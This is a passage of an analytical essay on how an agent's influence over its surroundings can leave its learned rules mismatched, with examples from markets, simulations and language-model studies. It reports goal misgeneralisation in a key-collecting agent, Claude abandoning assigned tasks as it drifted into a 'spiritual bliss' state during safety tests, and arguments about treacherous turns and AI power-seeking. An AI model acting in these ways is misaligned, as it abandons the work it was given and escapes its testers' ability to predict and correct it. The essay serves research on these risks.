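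This large influence came with little mismatch. In every arrangement, the result placed first got the most clicks on average, so an engine that ranked results by clicks would have kept its existing ranking. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call the rankings "close to performatively stable". But clicks are only one measure of success. People may click on a result because it comes first even if the one below would have served them better, and an engine that learns from clicks won't detect this. The experiment also measured only how searchers respond, one search at a time. Website owners also respond, over months, by writing pages to suit the ranking, and some of them gain when the ranking fails.

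Hardt and colleagues also prove that power limits mismatch when several firms share a population and are at a Nash equilibrium. At this equilibrium, no firm could lower its loss by switching to another model while the others keep theirs, even after taking its own effects on people into account. A firm's mismatch is then at most *L*P, where *L* is the most its loss can change per unit of change in the data. If another model did better on the present data by more than *L*P, the firm would gain by switching to it, because the switch would change the data by at most P and so raise that model's loss by at most *L*P. No switch can lower the firm's loss at equilibrium, so there is no such model.

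For the coin that responds to its forecast, the performatively optimal forecast had a mismatch of 0.0044. If the forecaster can choose any θ from 0 to 0.5, P is about 0.067 and *L* is 1, so the theorem allows a mismatch about fifteen times as large as the actual one. A firm with hardly any power must have little mismatch at equilibrium, but a powerful firm may have a little or a lot. Any mismatch that remains at equilibrium is deliberate, because the firm gains more by steering people than by fitting the data they now produce.

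Competition reduces a firm's power. If people choose at random among ten similar firms, each firm has a tenth of a monopolist's power, and in one of Hardt and colleagues' models, competition between just two firms reduces each one's power to zero. Firms that act together regain the monopolist's power. Something similar should happen if ten firms buy the same model from one supplier, as with the many copies of the navigation app.

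### A trader that moves the price

Researchers have measured the effect of an agent's own actions especially closely in financial markets, where buying a stock pushes up its price. According to the square-root law of price impact, an order moves the price on average by

I = *c*σ√(Q/V).

Q is the size of the order, which traders usually split into many smaller ones, and V is the market's total daily trading volume. The daily volatility, σ, is the typical size of a day's price change, and *c* is a coefficient not far from 1.

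If *c* is 1 and σ is 2%, an order for 0.01% of daily volume moves the price by 2% × √0.0001, which is 0.02%, or 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent). An order 25 times as large, for 0.25% of daily volume, moves it by 10 basis points. Suppose a trader has tested a signal with the smaller orders and found that it predicts price rises of 10 basis points. With the larger orders, the trader's own buying pushes the price up by the whole predicted rise, and this cost cancels the expected gain.

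This calculation assumes that every share is bought at the final price. According to *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026), the price also follows a square root while the order is in progress, so the early shares cost less and the average cost is two-thirds of the final move. The table applies this to a stock with a daily volume of $1 billion, leaving out fees and the cost of selling again.

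| Order | Share of daily volume | Final price move (basis points) | Average cost (basis points) | Profit from a 10-point edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 1.3 | $87 |
| $2.5 million | 0.25% | 10 | 6.7 | $833 |
| $5.6 million | 0.56% | 15 | 10 | $0 |
| $10 million | 1% | 20 | 13.3 | −$3,333 |

The $2.5 million order is the most profitable, because its last share breaks even and any further share would lose money. A fund that puts $10 million into every signal loses $3,333 each time. It would earn $833 by stopping at $2.5 million, so its mismatch is the difference, $4,167. A trader who has only $100,000 and also puts everything into each signal has no mismatch, because any smaller order would earn less.

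In this example, mismatch grows with influence, but only because the rule doesn't account for order size. A fund whose rule includes the square-root formula would buy $2.5 million worth. It would earn 3.3 basis points per dollar, compared with the small trader's 8.7, but no other order size would earn it more in total, so this lower return isn't mismatch.

The square-root law has held up well in recent data. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, analysed the orders of all trading accounts in liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They estimated the exponent separately for 2,299 cases, counting a stock twice if it traded actively both before and after a change of trading system in 2015. The average exponent was 0.489. The estimates varied about as much as sampling error alone would produce if the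 true exponent were exactly a half for every stock. The average coefficient was 0.842, so an order has to reach 0.35% of daily volume, rather than 0.25%, to move the price by 10 points.

In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) reports a much smaller test on Apple shares. The estimated exponent was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66. The data didn't show who had placed which order, so Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged together. This probably inflates the coefficient, which was 0.69 before a correction and 0.34 after it. With the lower figure, moving the price by 10 points would take 2.2% of daily volume. The trade size at which an edge disappears is therefore much less certain than the square-root relationship.

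The law also fails for very small orders. Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2018), in *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact*, studied about eight million orders by institutional investors in the United States from 2007 to 2010. Impact grew roughly with the square root of order size for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume, but roughly in proportion to size for smaller orders. If an order for 0.1% moves the price by 6.3 points, one for 0.01% would move it by 0.6 points instead of the 2 points expected from the square-root law. A trader who judged from such small orders would be even less prepared for the cost of large ones.

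*Co-impact* (2018), which uses the same database, found that as orders get smaller, the price move stops shrinking at about 0.01% of daily volume and stays above zero. This happens because investors often trade the same stock in the same direction, so a small order tends to coincide with others, and the market responds to the total. If 25 funds each buy 0.01% of daily volume on the same signal, they buy 0.25% together and push the price up by 10 points. That is enough to cancel the signal's edge, even though no single fund has much influence.

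A price rise after a purchase may not be self-induced, because traders buy when they expect prices to rise. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) presents evidence from Tokyo that purchases raise prices mechanically. The square-root law holds even for the small orders into which traders split large ones, once the market has had time to digest them. Researchers still disagree about why the law has this form. *On Bonart's interpretation* criticises a recent explanation for assuming that an order's average impact is about as large as the random movement of the price over the same trades, which isn't true in general.

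### Newly invented options

A trader can put the square-root formula into a rule because other people's orders have already shown how prices respond. No such record exists for things that an agent invents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this with the taste for sweetness in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that nobody should build superhuman AI with present methods. People learned to make substances that their ancestors never met, including sucralose, which is hundreds of times as sweet as sugar and supplies almost no energy. Watching those ancestors eat fruit would not have revealed whether they cared about the sweetness or the energy, because no food then available offered one without the other.

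Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar of AI systems. Training rewards behaviour that works in the training situations, and many different preferences could produce that behaviour. A more capable system can invent options that its training didn't include, and the ones it likes best may have little to do with what its developers wanted.

This gives a reason to expect an agent's changes to disturb the regularities its rules rely on. The rule "sweet things supply energy" is true of a particular set of foods. Somebody choosing among ripe fruits stays within that set, but somebody who can synthesise thousands of compounds and keeps the sweetest will probably leave it, and trying more compounds makes this more likely. Selecting for sweetness also favours exceptions to the rule, as in the extremal version of Goodhart's law.

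Sucralose is an ambiguous example, however. It makes the taste for sweetness useless for getting energy. But most people who use it already get more than enough energy, and a drink without calories may be better for them than one full of sugar. In terms of health, sucralose may therefore repair an earlier mismatch, which would make it counteractive niche construction. Yudkowsky and Soares ask a different question, whether an agent's preferences match the purpose of the process that produced them. Someone who simply enjoys sweetness loses nothing, by their own standards, when it comes without energy.

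Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, criticised an earlier version of the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He discusses Yudkowsky's example of ice cream, which served the same purpose as sucralose. Our ancestors had no ice cream, and modern people came to like it by eating it and finding it rewarding. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding a system for bad actions, which is within their control. The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book in 2025, objected that developers can observe a system in a very wide range of situations, including ones chosen to expose its faults, and can shape its behaviour much more precisely than natural selection shaped ours.

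These objections are convincing for options that developers can think of, because developers can add them to the training or the tests. They are weaker for a system more inventive than its developers, the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Pope's point about experience still applies there, but it doesn't settle whether the outcome is good. An agent that keeps learning will gain experience of its own inventions, and what it learns depends on what rewards it. Somebody who tries a diet drink can discover that it doesn't relieve hunger, but may also develop a taste for it.

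### Arranging the world to suit the rules

Agents also use their influence to preserve the regularities they rely on. In *The Stabilization of Environments* (1995), Kristian Hammond, Timothy Converse and Joshua Grass proposed that an agent could change its environment to suit itself. AI researchers had usually matched an agent to its environment by designing it for that environment or by letting it learn. Hammond and his co-authors demonstrated their method with a program called FIXPOINT, whose performance improved as it stabilised its surroundings. A cook does something similar by always returning the knives to the same drawer, so that the heuristic "reach into the top drawer" keeps working.

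In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* (1996), David Kirsh represents a task as a network of states connected by actions. An agent can change the network itself, for example by removing states in which it would have to make a choice, or by changing what an action leads to. It can also make the task easier to think about without changing the network. Somebody assembling a bookcase might lay out the screws in the order they'll need them, so that the next screw is always the right one. Kirsh argues that no creature's design can suit every task, so creatures that can redesign their surroundings have an advantage over those that can only adapt to them.

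Influence reduces mismatch in these cases. The cook's habit works only if nobody else moves the knives, and a cook with authority over the kitchen can make sure of that. Laland and Brown's argument that humans are well adapted to modern life depends partly on the same idea. But stabilising one part of the environment can disturb another. For example, people burn fuel to keep their homes at a steady temperature, and this changes the climate their farms and cities are suited to.

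A slow learner can also end up well matched to its surroundings if they change to suit its habits. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues simulated this in *Free-Energy Minimization in Joint Agent-Environment Systems* (2018), using "free energy" to measure the misfit between an agent and its environment. Their agent learns the most efficient route to a destination. In some simulations its movements also unintentionally change the ground, much as walkers wear a path across a lawn. Agent and ground adjust to each other, and where they end up depends on how readily each changes. However, the simulated ground had no interests of its own, unlike the people and rival agents that a deployed system may affect.

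### Simulated farmers and unruly grids

Two simulations from 2026 show agents learning to change their surroundings. *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) places four agents on a grid with three kinds of plant. The most nourishing plant is rare because a useless weed crowds it out. The third plant grows wild in random places and supplies a little food. The agents can carry seeds and water, remove plants and eat, but nobody tells them to farm.

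At first the agents gathered wild food. Where wild food was scarce and they gave enough weight to future rewards, they learned to remove weeds in summer and to spread seeds and water in winter. They also moved around less, and the nourishing plant became much more common. So the supply of their best food grew along with their influence on the grid.

The agents didn't farm when wild food was plentiful from the start. The researchers think farming would still have been better, but gathering worked too well for the agents to discover this. In another simulation, wild food became scarce and then plentiful again. The agents switched to farming and kept doing it. If farming is better in both conditions, they had no reason to switch back, so this isn't adaptive lag, although it looks like it.

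Farming failed with more than about five agents, because some ate what others had grown without doing any of the work. It succeeded again when the researchers let agents with high rewards produce copies with the same policy, and the population then grew to 32, the maximum allowed. So how well an agent can improve its surroundings depends on what the other agents do.

These results count against the idea that influence always brings mismatch, but they don't test what happens when an agent changes its environment faster than it can learn. The grid was reset after each episode of 1,024 steps, so no changes carried over, and the agents had a million episodes to learn how the same kind of world responds.

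In *Control of Cellular Automata by Moving Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnoli, Sellami and colleagues (2026) gave agents a different task. The agents tried to bring the share of cells that were on, across a whole grid, to a target. Each agent saw a block of nine cells and could switch the middle one on or off. On a grid that kept every change, agents learned to switch cells on where too few were on and off where too many were, and they came close to the target.

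The agents did worse when the cells also followed their own rules. On one grid, an "off" cell switched on whenever all its neighbours were off. Without agents, the share of "on" cells never settled below 38%. Agents that tried to switch everything off learned the right response to almost every situation, but only reduced the share to about 30%.

The Game of Life, a set of rules under which patterns of cells grow, move and die out, was harder still. Agents that tried to keep 1% to 3% of the cells on learned a policy that always wiped out every pattern. They also couldn't learn to restart an empty area, because any single cell they switched on there died on the next step. By wiping out the patterns, they had removed the conditions in which their actions made a difference. Agents that tried to switch on the whole grid got about 6% of the cells on.

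The comparison suggests that stabilising an environment is easiest where changes stay as the agent left them. It doesn't show that influence causes mismatch, because even the teams of 20 agents had little control over a grid of 10,000 cells, and some targets were close to impossible under its rules. An agent with more influence might have done better.

### Reasoning and learning after deployment

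The first premise, that agents rely on rules fitted to earlier conditions, seems less true of agents that can reason. A dog that finds spilled antifreeze may drink it because it likes the taste, while a person can read the label. Reasoning lets an agent work out what will happen in conditions it has never encountered, including those it is about to create. Some language models also stopped copying the errors in their own transcripts once they reasoned before each answer.

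But reasoning also depends on what an agent has learned. People read a label only if they suspect something might be wrong, and past experience shapes what they suspect. An agent may reason correctly from a model of the world that its own actions have made outdated. Reasoning also increases influence, since an agent that can predict the properties of new compounds can invent more of them. Better reasoning therefore reduces mismatch overall only if the agent's foresight keeps up with its inventions.

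Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating after deployment, could weaken the premise that the agent adapts too slowly. How well it works depends on how soon the agent learns about its mistakes. A coding agent can find out within minutes whether its program passes the tests, but it may take a year to find out that the program's structure makes new features hard to add. By then it may have used the same structure in hundreds of other programs.

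In performative prediction, when sensitivity is above the threshold, an agent may do better to adjust gradually than to retrain fully.

Influence can also help an agent learn. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues needed five months to collect clicks from 85 volunteers, whereas a search engine with many millions of users could run the same experiment in far less time. A large firm can also try several policies at once and compare their effects. So an agent with more influence may learn faster, although its learning need not speed up as much as the changes do.

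### An illustrative model of lag

A small model shows how these speeds combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data. Imagine that rules lie along a line, and that the gap, *g*, is the distance between the agent's rule and the ideal rule for present conditions. In each period, changes in the environment would move the ideal rule a distance *v* further away. Stabilising the environment neutralises a share *c* of that movement. The agent then closes a fraction η of the gap. If we measure the gap just before the agent adapts,

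gₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)gₜ + (1 − *c*)*v*.

The gap stops changing when the agent closes as much in each period as the environment adds, so that η*g* = (1 − *c*)*v*. The lasting gap is therefore

*g* = (1 − *c*)*v*/η.

| Movement per period, *v* | Share neutralised, *c* | Fraction of gap closed, η | Lasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |

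Doubling the movement doubles the lasting gap, and either neutralising half the movement or adapting twice as fast brings the gap back to 4. The gap is a distance between rules, not a loss of performance. If the loss grows with the square of the gap, as it does for a forecast judged by squared error, doubling the gap quadruples the mismatch. If the rule tolerates small deviations, the gap may not reduce performance at all until it passes some limit.

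A gap lasts only if the environment keeps changing. Once the environment stops, a gap of 4 shrinks by a quarter each period and falls below 1 after five periods. A firm with enormous influence may therefore have no lasting mismatch if it transformed its market once and now leaves it alone, while a smaller firm that changes its market every month may never catch up.

An agent with more influence can have less mismatch than one without any, because outside causes such as weather and competitors move the ideal rule for both. Suppose these causes move it by 3 in each period and η is 0.25. An agent that can do nothing about the movement has a lasting gap of 12. A more influential agent might add a movement of 1 through its own side effects but neutralise half of the total of 4. That would leave a movement of 2 in each period and a lasting gap of 8.

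More influence may change *v*, *c* and η. If an agent becomes ten times as influential and *v* rises from 1 to 10, the lasting gap rises from 4 to 40 when *c* stays at 0 and η at 0.25. If the agent instead learns to neutralise 80% of the movement (*c* = 0.8) and close half of the gap each period (η = 0.5), the gap stays at 4. The gap grows only if *v* increases by a larger factor than η/(1 − *c*) does.

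The argument that more influence brings more mismatch therefore works for agents that keep using their growing influence to change things their rules depend on, and that neither prevent nor foresee most of the harm to those rules. It also requires that their learning doesn't speed up enough to compensate, and that the resulting gap is large enough to affect performance.

The fund that puts all its money into every signal meets these conditions for a while. It has no mismatch until its orders reach $2.5 million. If it reinvests its profits, its mismatch then rises to $833 per trade when its orders reach $5.6 million. At that size its profit is zero, so it stops growing. Its mismatch could rise further only if new investors added money.

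## Does mismatch make behaviour less predictable?

"Predictable" can mean that an observer can foresee an agent's actions from its past actions, that an observer can foresee the results, or that repeated runs of the agent agree. Mismatch can change one of these without changing the others. For example, a fund that has grown too large for its trading rule loses money, but anyone who knows the rule can still tell what the fund will buy next.

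A moth circling a lamp is badly mismatched to its environment, but its behaviour is easy to predict. One explanation is that night-flying insects stay upright by keeping their backs towards the brightest part of their surroundings, which used to be the sky. Near a lamp, this reflex tilts them and makes them circle. Someone who has watched a few moths can predict roughly what the next one will do and where it will end up.

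An amateur playing a strong chess engine can predict the result but not the engine's moves, since an amateur who could predict the moves could play just as well as the engine. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself. The amateur predicts the win from the engine's goal and skill, and mismatch would weaken that prediction. If a tournament suddenly counted stalemate as a loss for the stronger side, an engine built for the old rules would still play moves that the amateur couldn't predict, but it would win less reliably.

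Whether an agent's runs agree with each other is a separate question from whether an observer can predict them. A chess engine that always searches to the same depth on a single processor chooses the same move whenever it meets the same position, even though its opponents can't foresee that move. Someone who throws a die to choose between rock, paper and scissors will play a different sequence each time, but over a thousand rounds will win about a third of the rounds against any opponent.

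Mismatch often makes an agent's actions easier to predict, because an agent that keeps following its old rule in a new environment acts as its past behaviour would lead an observer to expect. Hamon and colleagues' simulated gatherers adapted instead, taking up farming when wild food was scarce. An observer who had only seen them gather would have predicted their actions better if they had failed to learn. When an agent does keep its old rule, though, the results will surprise anyone who expects the rule to work as well as before.

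### When the record doesn't settle what comes next

An observer's expectations are also fitted to past conditions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. In training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. In testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

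During training, an agent that wants keys and an agent that wants open boxes behave alike, so an observer can't tell from the training record which one it is watching. After a few rounds under the new conditions, the observer could predict the key collector quite well, so the uncertainty is temporary. Mismatch doesn't cause it, because the observer would be just as unsure beforehand about an agent that had learned the intended goal.

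An agent may also have learned several rules that agreed under the old conditions but conflict under the new ones. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, a model can add the new number correctly or continue the pattern of its earlier answers. Both rules give the same total while those answers are right, but they can disagree once the transcript contains errors, and chance may decide which one the model follows. Two runs then agree about 90% of the time if the model follows one rule 95% of the time, but only half the time if it follows each rule equally often. Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy, not which rule a model was following, so this is only one possible reading of their results.

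### Learners that overreact together

Feedback can make small differences grow until nobody can foresee an agent's actions, even if the agent contains no randomness. Piliouras and Yu (2022) prove in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that this can happen when several learners forecast an outcome that their forecasts affect. Their example is a group of hedge funds that predict prices and move them by trading.

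In their model, each case has a list of features, **x**, and learner *i* makes its forecast by multiplying the features by its weights, θⁱ, and adding up the results. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. The outcome is

*y* = (θ⁰ − λ₁θ¹ − … − λₙθⁿ)·**x** + noise.

Here θ⁰ describes how the outcome would depend on the features without any forecasts, and λᵢ is the influence of learner *i*, which could represent a fund's capital. The collective influence, L, is the sum of the λᵢ. Because of the minus signs, a higher forecast lowers the outcome. This fits drivers who avoid a road when they hear it will be busy better than it fits funds, whose buying would normally push a price up.

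In each round, every learner sees data that all the current models have shaped. It multiplies each of its weights by e^(−η*g*), where *g* is the slope of its average squared error with respect to that weight, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learning rate, η, sets how strongly the learner reacts to the slope. The learner treats the data as given and ignores how its new weights will affect the next round.

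If no feature is redundant, there is exactly one stable set of models, and Piliouras and Yu show that in this setting it is also the optimal one. They prove that for any fixed amount of influence, learning converges to this set if the learning rates are small enough, subject to some technical conditions. Every learner must start with some weight on every feature, but the learners can start with different weights and learn at somewhat different rates. Learning with very small steps resembles a ball rolling down into a bowl with a single lowest point, while large steps can carry the ball across the bowl to a higher point on the other side.

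They then fix the learning rate and increase the influence. With two features, they prove that the system becomes chaotic once L passes a threshold, which they call a carrying capacity. In the proof, all learners start with the same weights and learn at the same rate, so they stay identical, and a single number *p*, the weight on the first feature, describes all of them. In the example they simulate,

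pₜ₊₁ = pₜ / (pₜ + (1 − pₜ)e^(α(pₜ − 0.7))), with α = 20η(1 + L).

The stable weight is 0.7, and α sets how sharply the learners correct a deviation from it. Multiplying η by some factor has the same effect as multiplying 1 + L by it. A weight close to 0.7 will converge to it if α is less than 2/(0.7 × 0.3), or about 9.5. At a learning rate of 0.05, L has to stay below about 8.5 for this to happen.

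The table gives every third value of *p* from this formula, with η = 0.05.

| Round | L = 4 | L = 14 | L = 14, start at 0.21 | L = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 18 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 21 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

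Piliouras and Yu simulated the case with L = 14 and a starting weight of 0.20, and found chaotic behaviour that persisted when the learners had only noisy estimates of the slope. The two columns for L = 14 start 0.01 apart and look similar for several rounds, but by round 21 one weight is more than twice the other. An observer who knew the formula but had measured the starting weight slightly wrong could predict only the first few rounds.

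The theorem uses Li–Yorke chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that this happens whenever a continuous rule for updating a single number has a cycle of length three.

Systems that are chaotic by this definition can still be easy to predict. With L = 19, the weight settles into a cycle of about 0.13, 1.00 and 0.97. The system counts as chaotic because this cycle has length three, but an observer would see a regular pattern, and a small error in measuring the starting weight would die out. Chaotic starting points exist, but a starting point chosen at random might never be one of them.

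The long-run average of *p* is predictable even when single rounds are not. Each round changes the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) by −α(*p* − 0.7). That logarithm stays within limits, so over a long time the changes must average zero, and *p* must average 0.7. The first 21 values with L = 14 already average 0.69. Two runs from exactly the same start also agree in every round.

In this model, unpredictable behaviour and mismatch occur together, because whenever *p* differs from 0.7, another weight would fit the current data better. The cause is that the learners react too strongly, which is the opposite of adaptive lag. When L is 14, cutting the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the weight converge again.

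The theorem also applies to a single learner with enough influence. Adding learners leads to chaos only if each one adds influence. If each has an influence of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.05, 17 learners can settle at 0.7 but 18 can't. If new learners take influence from existing ones, as when firms divide up the same customers, L and the behaviour stay the same.

### Do language models repeat their mistakes?

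Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether repeated runs of a language model fail in the same way. They split a model's average error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 12 every time has a squared error of 4, all from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

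One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. On the tasks with a known right answer, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers also split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had a clearly higher share of variance, although its accuracy was about the same, and the software problems showed a similar pattern. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this could still be a property of the questions, in which case the correlation would reveal little about the models.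 A short argument may make only one or two of the answer choices look plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them.

The effect of model size was mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions and stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the target, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did.

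Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when its runs agree more. If bias² falls from 8 to 0.5 and variance from 2 to 0.5, the share rises from 20% to 50%, but the answers are less scattered. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that a model with a tiny total error can have a share close to 1 and might still pursue a harmful goal effectively. In replies to the post, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that they had overstated some of the implications for alignment. They maintained that the link with task length is very robust, and that a large share of variance is still good news because a model's unwanted behaviour would then differ between runs.

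The study doesn't measure mismatch, because it never compares a model with one better fitted to the same conditions. But a model's later reasoning depends on its earlier reasoning, so an early chance difference could grow, as it does among the overreacting learners. Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up unless something corrects it, but they didn't test this mechanism. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. This is hard to do with actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

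### Models in conversation with themselves

Feedback can also make runs more alike. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on 200 conversations of 30 turns each in which Claude Opus 4 talked to a copy of itself. The conversations tended to move from questions about consciousness to expressions of gratitude and then to spiritual themes, a pattern the company called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls that basically all the conversations followed this course.

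An observer could therefore predict where a conversation was heading, but not its exact sentences. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* as the repeated amplification of small biases. If each reply strengthened some tendency by 10%, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies. Conversation length also matters. According to the passage that Nautilus quotes, when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns on average, typically before reaching the spiritual stage.

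The drift also occurred when the model had a task. In automated safety tests, some of which assigned harmful roles, it reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one interaction, it began by planning a criminal network and ended with short lines about a "gateless gate". Unlike the drift in the free conversations, this was a loss of performance, because the model abandoned an assigned task. Mismatch is a reasonable explanation, since a partner that keeps mirroring the model's own mood was probably rare in its training.

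Ko and Geiping studied 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Copies of the same model tended to end up with a characteristic style. Claude Haiku, for example, often commented on the conversation itself. To show that different models end in different places, they divide the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's final replies. They note that this score is above 1 for every model, but it can't be below 1, because the distance between two groups of replies includes the spread within both. Two models with identical patterns of replies would score 2, and seven of the eight models scored between 1.50 and 2.39. Better evidence comes from repeated runs of selected models, which returned to similar regions, and from conversations without assigned sides, which showed the same pattern.

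When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each talked to itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end point, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. To predict how a model will end a conversation, an observer therefore also has to know which model it is talking to.

A record of one model's behaviour may not apply to its successor. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, reports that the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%), but performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%). The figure for Opus 4 is lower than the 2025 account suggests, perhaps because the later tests sorted topics differently.

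Conversations of this kind can also change what a model does afterwards. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had models talk to themselves for 60 messages and then gave them safety tests. Several models, not only Claude, reached the spiritual state. Models gave safe responses more often after a conversation than without one, and most often after reaching that state. Testing each model without a conversation first would have missed this improvement.

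### What follows for predictions of power-seeking

Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Others have added power to the list. If influence can cause mismatch, one might hope the mismatch makes power-seeking less likely, or at least less successful.

On one reading, an agent's influence undermines the competence that gained it. This limits the agent only if its mismatch grows with its influence, which requires the conditions given earlier. The mismatch must also weaken the skills the agent needs to keep its position. A firm whose advertising no longer works may still own the only bridge across the river. The agent must also lose more effectiveness than its rivals, because people and institutions rely on rules fitted to the world before the agent changed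 it too. If the agent becomes 20% less effective and everybody who might stop it becomes 50% less effective, the agent has gained an advantage over them.

Even if influence does undermine the agent, the agent may seek just as much power as before. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but he won't try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that agents have several goals at once. Money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

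Both object to the step from "power would help" to "the agent will seek power". The step from "power would harm its competence" to "the agent won't seek power" fails for similar reasons. The agent may not foresee the harm, like the fund that puts $10 million into every signal. It may foresee the harm but accept it because it values the influence more, or it may seek further power to stop its surroundings from changing. Gallow finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires is somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance. Such an agent might avoid disrupting its environment, but it might also try to control more of it.

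On the other reading, tests made before an agent gained influence are a weaker guide to its conduct afterwards. This can happen without mismatch. The agent's influence must create situations that the testers didn't reproduce and that affect its choices, and the test results must be compatible with different conduct in those situations. The key collector met both conditions once there were more keys than boxes. A treacherous turn, in which the agent's policy suits it both before and after it gains power, would also meet them. The problem is less serious for testers who can keep watching the agent and still correct it, because they can learn from its new behaviour.

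Learning that evidence is weaker than it seemed can raise or lower an estimate. Suppose testers think an untested system has a 10% chance of seeking power over people, and good test results reduce this to 2%. If they then learn that the tests don't predict how an influential agent will behave, their estimate for such an agent returns to 10%. If bad results had raised the estimate to 50%, it would fall back to 10%. Weaker evidence is therefore no reason to expect less power-seeking in general, and after reassuring tests it is a reason to expect more.

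The first reading is weaker if the agent has a general ability to plan, because it can then foresee that its methods will fail and change them in time. It holds only for an agent that is clever enough to gain great influence but too foolish to see what that influence does to its own methods. Thorstad's "wise fool problem" is a similar objection to some arguments that AI systems will seize power. Those arguments assume systems that are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand the reasons against it. But planning helps only if the agent's foresight keeps up with the changes it makes.

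Planning also weakens the second reading if the testers know the agent's goals. They can then predict results in conditions they never tested, just as an amateur can predict that a chess engine will win. They couldn't make such predictions in this way if the agent were only a collection of habits.

If testers are wrong about an agent's goals, better planning makes their predictions worse. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans using separate models of how the world works and what is rewarding. Improving its model of the world should make it less likely to fail through incompetence in new conditions. But if its model of what is rewarding is biased, the same improvement makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal. A better planner in the box experiment would have collected the useless keys faster, while testers who thought its goal was to open boxes would have expected it to ignore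 them.
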